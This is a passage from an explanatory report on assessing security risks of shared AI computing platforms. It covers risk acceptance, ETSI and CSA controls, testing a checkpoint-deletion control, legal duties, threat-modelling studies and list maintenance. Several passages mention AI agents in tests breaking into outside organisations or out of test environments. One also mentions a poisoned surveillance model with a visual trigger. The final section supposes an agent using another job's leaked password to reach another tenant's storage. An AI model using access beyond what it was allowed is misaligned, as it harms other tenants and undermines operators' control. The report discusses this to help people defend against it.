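A matrix using the bands from the X and Y example would not have shown most of this. Eviction and theft of the model would both score 5, eviction because it is almost certain and theft because it is so expensive. Isolation and sabotage would both score 1, although the middle estimate for one is six times that for the other.

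A smaller risk can be worth fixing first if its fix is cheaper or more effective. Suppose that restricting high-priority requests costs $5,000 in staff time and prevents 90% of evictions, which saves about $102,000 per year. If better protection for A's parameters costs $100,000 and halves the chance of theft, it saves about $79,000 per year. The operator should restrict high-priority requests this week, while A plans the larger project.

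### Losses too rare to count

For the theft of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, the record of past thefts is almost useless as a guide. Suppose that 20 developers had each gone five years without a confirmed theft. This would make 100 company-years with no thefts, which sounds reassuring. But if the true chance were 3% per year, there would still be a chance of about 5% of seeing none:

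$$(1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.05$$

The record would therefore make a rate far above 3% unlikely, but we could hardly use it to tell 3% from 0.01%. If a theft cost $1 billion, the expected loss would be $30 million per year at 3% and $100,000 at 0.01%. The record also omits any thefts that went unnoticed or unreported.

An average is also a poor basis for this decision. A $50 million loss might bankrupt tenant A, but the $158,000 in the table makes that loss look like an ordinary business cost. If the thief used a very capable model to attack others, some of the harm would fall on people who had no say in how well A protected the model.

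Assessors can instead set a required level of protection. ANSSI suggests asking whether a model needs to stay confidential and whether it has significant value to the organisation. If so, its owner decides which attackers it must withstand, for example by choosing one of RAND's security levels. The assessor then checks every copy of the model against the measures for that level and records any missing measure as a finding, even if nobody can say how likely theft is. If A chose a level that required encryption for every stored copy, one unencrypted checkpoint on a forgotten disk would be a finding.

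Choosing the level still involves a judgement about likelihood, since an owner who plans for spies must think spying is possible. But the owner makes that judgement openly and only once, and an assessor can test the result. The drawback is that a required level doesn't itself limit spending, so the owner should compare the cost of the next level with the cost of other ways to reduce the harm, such as training a less capable model or keeping fewer copies.

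### Who may accept a risk

Accepting a risk means knowingly deciding not to reduce it further. An organization has to accept many of the listed risks, because fixing them all would cost more than the platform earns. The person who decides should be accountable for the possible loss and control the budget for preventing it. That person shouldn't be an engineer who is behind schedule or the assessor, who can only advise.

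On a shared platform, each party should accept a risk only if it would bear the loss itself. The operator can accept the risk of idle accelerators, but not the theft of A's parameters. Tenant D can accept slow answers, but it can't accept a leak of prompts on its users' behalf, and the law may require it to protect those prompts.

Suppose the container toolkit needs a security update, and A wants to delay it on its 96 servers for five days until a training job ends. Updating now would stop the job for two hours and cost $3,072. A is entitled to accept the risk to its own job and model, but someone who escaped from a container on those servers might also reach the shared storage, where B, C and D keep files. The operator could cut the connections from A's servers to the other tenants' storage for the five days, so that the remaining risk would fall mostly on A. Otherwise, B, C and D must agree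 to the delay, or A must update now.

Without a written agreement, the risk can end up with someone who doesn't know about it, as it did with many operators of exposed Ray clusters. CISA's directive deals with a similar gap through contracts. It doesn't bind companies that run systems for federal agencies, but in it CISA tells the agencies to review their contracts with those companies, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

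The contract between operator and tenant can use the four roles in *GB/T 45958-2025* to specify who decides about each kind of risk. The record of each accepted risk should include the entry, the estimated range of the loss, the reason for accepting it, the name of the person who accepted it and an end date. The acceptance of A's delayed update ends in five days. If the training job overruns, A has to ask for acceptance again, and by then the flaw may be in CISA's catalogue.

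## Turning entries into controls, tests and a list that stays current

After the operator and the tenants have decided which risks to reduce, someone has to turn each of those entries into a control (a measure that lowers the risk) and test whether it works. ETSI has done part of this work for its own list, and an assessor can learn from the threats for which it wrote a weak requirement or none.

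### From threats to requirements

ETSI's 2026 specification derives seven security services from the 2023 threat tables. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a supplier can skip every recommendation and still claim conformity.

| Service | Must the platform offer it? | What ETSI only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of models and data in transmission and storage | Yes | Keys that each tenant manages; checks for tampering |
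| Protection during processing | Yes | A protected link between processor and accelerator; resistance to denial of service |
| Accelerator isolation | Yes | Isolation in hardware |
| Training recovery | Yes, if it trains models | – |
| Detection of attacks on served models | No | The whole service |
| Log protection | Yes | Preventing or detecting changes to the logs |
| Model bill of materials | No | The whole service |

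A platform can therefore offer the log service without being able to tell whether an insider has deleted entries.

The specification has no table linking each threat to a service, so the assessor has to make the links. For example, the entry on theft of a model from storage corresponds to clause 5.2.2, under which the platform *shall* keep models and datasets confidential in storage and in transit. Annex B describes an encryption module for this, which gets its keys from a security management module. (Clause 5.2.2 points to B.4.2 for the encryption module, but the description is in B.4.3.) But it is only a recommendation that each tenant *should* manage its own keys. A platform whose operator holds all the keys can therefore conform, even though the operator's administrators could then decrypt tenant A's parameters.

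The entry on tampering with a stored model leads to weaker wording in clauses 5.1.3.2 and 5.2.2, under which the platform *should* be able to check a model's integrity before using it. The integrity protection module does this with checksums and digital signatures. The platform has to keep unauthorised people away from the file, but it doesn't have to detect tampering if one of them gets in. These priorities don't suit tenant D, which serves an open-weight model and has much more to fear from tampering than from theft.

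The components are optional too. ETSI replaced "shall" with "should" throughout Annex B in March 2026, two months before publication. An assessor shouldn't record a missing module as a failure if the platform provides the same protection in another way.

Any gap in the list carries over into the requirements. The threat tables have no entry on the scheduler, so none of the seven services and none of the 22 components in Annex B protects it.

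Security updates are also poorly covered. ETSI applies a baseline from EN 303 645, its standard for consumer devices such as smart cameras, which includes rules on updates. But it lists that standard as a reference not required for conformity, so a supplier could argue that the rules aren't binding. Many attacks on container toolkits and inference servers rely on old versions, so a customer should put a deadline for security updates in the contract.

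### SAFE-AI, the AI Controls Matrix and NIST's overlays

Assessors who want more detailed controls than ETSI's can use three American projects. Two build on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) links AI threats, many of them from MITRE ATLAS, to controls in that catalogue. It divides a system into four elements: environment, AI platform, AI model and AI data. For each threat, the assessor looks up which controls address it in each element, because the same control may need different checks in different elements. Least privilege, for instance, could mean limiting who can log in to a server in one element and who can download a model in another. The framework also covers the risk that remains after the controls are in place, and includes more than 30 pages of interview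 questions with answers.

SAFE-AI uses "AI platform" to mean only software, including the operating system, and puts servers, network and storage under "environment". Someone assessing a shared computing platform therefore needs both categories.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026, with 247 control objectives in 18 domains and a questionnaire of 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* shows that the previous version already had 243 objectives and the dedicated model security domain that Bregkou (2026) mentions when describing the update in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*. Anyone who has worked through the previous version therefore has little to redo. Open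 Security Architecture's page also maps the matrix to NIST's catalogue, which helps when the operator works with one framework and a tenant with the other. For example, NIST's control on enforcing access rules corresponds to three controls in the matrix.

The matrix comes with separate guidance for different roles, such as model providers and application providers. In the audit domain, most of the advice in Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) repeats the advice for all providers, so the roles there are more useful for deciding who owns a control than for learning how to build it.

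The Alliance is also preparing an annex on catastrophic risks. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026) gives the schedule: control language by September 2026, methods for validating the controls by December, and pilot assessments in the first half of 2027. Auditors who use the control language before the validation methods exist will have no agreed way to test it.

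NIST is well behind schedule on its own overlays, which are selections of controls from SP 800-53 adapted to one kind of system. It first aimed to publish a draft in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline and promised the first drafts by that fiscal year's third quarter, which ended on 30 June. In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed no draft. The project took that name in October, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a search for its documents should include both terms.

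The outline would be of limited use for a shared platform anyway. Its two examples are predicting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants. It also assumes the organisation already has NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems. A later volume for AI developers may suit tenant A better, but none of the five planned volumes is specifically about operating a shared platform.

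The assessor of the invented platform can use ETSI's clauses for what is specific to accelerators and training, and SAFE-AI's questions for interviews, and has no reason to wait for NIST.

### One entry from control to evidence

The invented platform's list includes an intruder who uses tenant B's stolen password to delete tenant A's checkpoints. The operator has written a control for this that allows only A's accounts to change or delete files in A's checkpoint folder.

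An auditor reads the policy, looks at the folder's permissions and sees that only user ID 2001, which belongs to A, can write to it. The storage administrator confirms this in an interview. The control passes, and every document the auditor has seen is accurate.

Then the assessor submits a job as tenant B that tries to delete a dummy file in A's folder, and the file disappears. The file server identifies users by number and accepts whatever number the client machine reports, as the network file system NFS does with its traditional login method. The platform lets tenants choose the user number for their containers. B's job ran under 2001, which is A's number, so the server treated the job as A's.

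Wiz's researchers got past SAP AI Core's network filter in a similar way, with a job that took on an exempt identity.

The operator could make the file server demand cryptographic proof of identity, which is the stronger fix but takes more work. Since each tenant has its own servers, there is also a quick fix, which is to make A's folder available only to A's 96 servers. The finished record looks like this:

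| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry | An intruder with tenant B's password deletes tenant A's checkpoints |
| Control | The file server offers A's folder only to A's servers |
| Owner | The operator's head of storage, by name |
| Test | On one of B's servers, a job with user number 2001 tries to read, overwrite and delete a dummy file in A's folder. Another job, with B's own number, deletes a dummy file in B's folder |
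| Expected result | Every attempt on A's folder fails and triggers an alert within five minutes. The deletion in B's folder succeeds |
| Stored evidence | The test script and its output, the file server's log and settings, the date and the tester's name |
| Repeat | Every month, after each change to the file server, and whenever a server moves to another tenant |

The deletion in B's folder checks the test itself. Without it, a mistyped path or a broken script would look the same as a working control. The test needs repeating after a server moves to another tenant because tenants lend each other idle servers. If A lends one to C and nobody updates the file server's settings, C's jobs can reach A's folder.

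The evidence should be stored where the head of storage can't edit it, because that person is responsible for the control. The test takes a few minutes on one accelerator and costs less than $1.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for a follow-up assessment after each fix, which here means running the same test again. A new screenshot of the permissions wouldn't show that the fix worked, because the old one was correct too.

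### Design reviews, purchases and penetration tests

A risk list takes the least effort to use before anyone has built anything. In 2019, the security company Trail of Bits published a threat model of Kubernetes alongside its code review. The threat model covered the main components, including the scheduler, and included diagrams of how data moved between zones with different levels of trust. An operator can do the same on a smaller scale whenever someone proposes a change. If B and C ask for a shared folder, for example, the reviewer adds it to the diagram and considers each type of attacker at the new boundary.

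Buyers can turn entries into questions for suppliers, but they need to treat the answers with care. The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public register, STAR, where suppliers publish completed questionnaires. A Level 1 self-assessment involves no outside audit, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reports that the quality of such self-assessments has varied. The Alliance now offers automated grading by an AI tool, but the tool grades what the supplier wrote, so a well-written but untrue answer could still score well.

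A buyer also has to check which questionnaire the supplier completed. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Dedicated Inference, Managed APIs, Training* (2026) is for a service that trains and runs AI models, but it shows the Level 1 questionnaire for ordinary cloud services, with answers of yes, no or not applicable. A buyer could easily mistake that for an assessment of AI security.

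Questions that ask for a fact or a recent test are harder to answer with a policy document:

| Easy to answer on paper | More revealing |
|---|---|
| Do you isolate tenants? | What can two customers on one server share, and when did you last try to cross between them? |
| Do you encrypt stored models? | Which of your employees could decrypt ours today? |
| Do you install security updates? | Which version of the container toolkit is on each server, and when did you install it? |
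| Do you back up training jobs? | When did you last resume a job from a backup, and how long did it take? |

In a penetration test, people with permission try to break in. Each entry can give them a starting point, a target and a limit. For the checkpoint entry, they start with an ordinary account at B and try to reach a dummy file in A's folder without touching A's real files. Wiz's researchers also used ordinary customer accounts to test AI services. If AI agents run the test, the operator should block their access to everything outside the agreed targets, because agents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests broke into outside organisations.

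### A crisis exercise

An exercise tests whether people know what to do when the controls fail. ANSSI ran one with cybersecurity and AI specialists at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Its *Situation Information file & guiding questions* lays out a six-day scenario, which the players worked through in a little over two hours. Every 10 or 15 minutes, the organisers gave them a piece of news and a few questions to discuss.

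In the scenario, researchers find a flaw in an AI office assistant from a fictional company, NeuralForge. Attackers use it to steal a trading company's data and demand money. Then an airport's video surveillance system, also made by NeuralForge, reports armed people who aren't there and automatically orders an evacuation. At the end, NeuralForge discovers that someone had poisoned the training data of both products. The surveillance model had learned to react to a particular symbol, and the attackers had hired people to hold it up in front of the cameras.

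The poisoning came out only at 4:40 pm, in the last piece of news, so questions about isolating model training came very late. This suits an audience made up mostly of companies that use AI, who would probably learn about a poisoned dataset from their supplier. The operator of an AI computing platform should start its exercise much closer to the cause. The file is a plan for moderators, so it doesn't show how well the players did.

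An exercise on the invented platform could begin at 9:00 with the news that A's training job can't resume. At 9:15, a storage administrator finds the checkpoint folder empty. At 9:30, B says its developers were asleep when its account deleted the files, and at 9:45, A asks whether its parameters were also copied. The players would have to find out who is allowed to lock B's account, which would also stop B's legitimate jobs, and whether they can tell from the logs if A's parameters were copied. The exercise takes four or five people one morning and uses no accelerator time.

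### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each token of training data. If tenant A trains all 400 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, the total is

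$$6 \times (400 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{25}.$$

A would then be above the threshold. But many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If A's model used 5% of them, the total would be about 10<sup>24</sup>, a tenth of the threshold.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. The code lists measures such as a register of every device and place that holds a model's parameters, but signatories may use others that achieve the same goals. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download.

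These duties fall on the developer, but a tenant such as A rents its infrastructure and can't inspect most of it. The tenant needs a contract that gives it the operator's test results.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train must publish how they protect unreleased parameters from theft and unauthorised changes. They must follow what they publish, but the law doesn't prescribe specific controls. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also aimed at the largest developers. Tenant A is below California's threshold even by the higher estimate.

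*GB/T 45958-2025* isn't binding by itself, because the "T" marks a recommended standard. It can become binding through a contract, or if a law or regulation refers to it. Under China's Standardisation Law, a company that publicly declares which standards it follows has to meet them. ETSI's specification is also voluntary, so its "shall" binds only suppliers who claim to conform or have promised to in a contract.

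### How many threats people find

The best-known test of a threat list concerns STRIDE, a Microsoft method named for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Users go through a diagram of the system and ask which of the six could happen at each part.

In *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) had 57 master's students apply STRIDE in teams. The students found an average of 1.8 valid threats per hour. About a fifth of the threats they reported were wrong, and they missed about two thirds of the threats in a reference analysis.

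Professionals using ETSI's tables may well do better, because the students were beginners and six categories are much vaguer than a list of specific threats. At 1.8 threats per hour, producing the tables' 37 entries from scratch would take more than 20 hours, while reading them takes less than an hour. But the study is still a strong reason not to trust one team's result, even if its table looks neat.

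Research with professionals is rarer. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma and colleagues, 2021) compared two methods with experts from the car industry. One group looked for all threats and then ranked them, while the other started from the most serious risks. The second group found twice as many high-priority threats, and the first found more minor ones and finished early. The study was small, but the result suggests starting with the assets whose loss would do the most harm, which on the invented platform are A's parameters.

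Stevens and colleagues introduced a structured method at New York City's cyber defence agency in *The Battle for New York* (2018). A month after the training, 20 of the 25 participants were still using it in their daily work. Within 120 days, measures the participants designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts and stopped the hijacking of five privileged accounts. The study had no comparison group, so some of this might have happened anyway. The method was a way of analysing what an organisation depends on, not a list of threats.

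Evidence on language models is still limited. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) asked five models to sort threats to 5G networks into STRIDE's categories and concluded that such models need adjusting for this work. Those models are now old, and sorting known threats is easier than finding unknown ones. NIST's draft guide of August 2026 has sample prompts for a related use, comparing an organisation's documents with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. However, MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* reports that NIST doesn't consider the prompts an assessment method and wants qualified people to review the output. A model that reads only documents would also have passed the control on A's checkpoint folder.

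### Objections to lists

Critics say risk lists create a false sense of completeness. A team that has ticked off every entry tends to stop looking for risks, and platforms that use the same list share its gaps. For instance, a team that relied on ETSI's tables could have worked carefully without ever asking who may set a job's priority.

Lists also go out of date. ETSI's tables date from 2023, before researchers had demonstrated bit flips in GPU memory or side channels between hardware partitions, and before AI agents began to break out of their test environments. The wording is general enough to cover some of these attacks, but a team that had never heard of them probably wouldn't think of them when reading the tables.

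Defenders of risk lists can answer that people are free to look for threats beyond the list. Without a list, people tend to return to the threats they already know, and even an incomplete one at least makes them consider others. Lists become outdated when they aren't maintained, and MITRE now updates its catalogue every month.

Neither side can point to a direct test, because none of these studies compared assessments of a shared AI platform with and without a list. But an assessor can estimate how much is missing. Two people work separately, one starting from the published list and the other from the drawing of the platform. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ threats, and $m$ of these are the same, the total number is roughly

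$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one person finds 60 threats, another finds 40, and 30 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 30 = 80. Together they have found 70, so about ten are still missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Here the estimate is probably too low, because both people will find the obvious threats and overlook the obscure ones. The assessor should therefore treat ten as a minimum.

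### Keeping the list current

Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for an independent assessment at least once a year, and for extra ones after significant changes such as a new model, a new regulation or a security incident. Tenant D may change its model every few weeks, so a full reassessment each time is unrealistic. It is better to decide in advance which entries each event reopens:

| Event | What to reopen |
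|---|---|
| A new tenant arrives, or a tenant starts serving the public | The asset entries for that tenant, and every pair of attacker and boundary that involves it |
| The operator buys a new type of accelerator or changes how tenants share one | The isolation entries, including any that the assessor rated as low because of the old hardware |
| A server moves to another tenant | The tests for storage access and leftover data |
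| CISA adds a flaw in the platform's software to its catalogue | The likelihood of each entry that depends on that software |
| ETSI or MITRE publishes a new version of its list | Only the differences from the previous version |
| The acceptance of a risk expires | That entry |
| An incident or near miss occurs | The entry it belongs to, or a new one |

Each row should name a person who will hear about the event. For new accelerators, that could be someone in the operator's purchasing department, which knows about them months before the security team does.

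US agencies now have common definitions for incidents that involve AI agents. On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes as voluntary. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or safeguards, and a near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become one. If an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, the agent's actions count as instructed, so the incident has a different cause even when the damage is the same.

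Suppose tenant A's model runs commands as part of its training. One night it finds a password that another job left in a shared folder, and tries to open tenant C's storage with it. A network rule blocks the connection, and nobody loses anything. The assessor can turn this near miss into an entry as follows:

1. Save the logs and write down what happened, in order, before anyone settles on an explanation.
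2. Find out whether something the model had read told it to do this. If so, the attacker is whoever wrote that text. Otherwise, the entry belongs under AI agents.
3. Compare the event with the existing list. It already has an entry for an agent that misuses its own job's credentials, but these belonged to another job, so the assessor adds a new entry.
4. Ask who else could have done the same. Any tenant's job could read that folder, so the list needs an entry for a hostile tenant too.
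5. Record which controls worked. The network rule did, but nothing had prevented the password from ending up in the folder or noticed it there.
6. Cancel the password, give both entries an owner and a rating, and write a test. The operator could leave a decoy password in the folder and check that any attempt to use it sets off an alarm.

The agencies recommend confirming that an incident is contained before agents go back to work. For A, this means the model gets its command line back only after the decoy has triggered the alarm.
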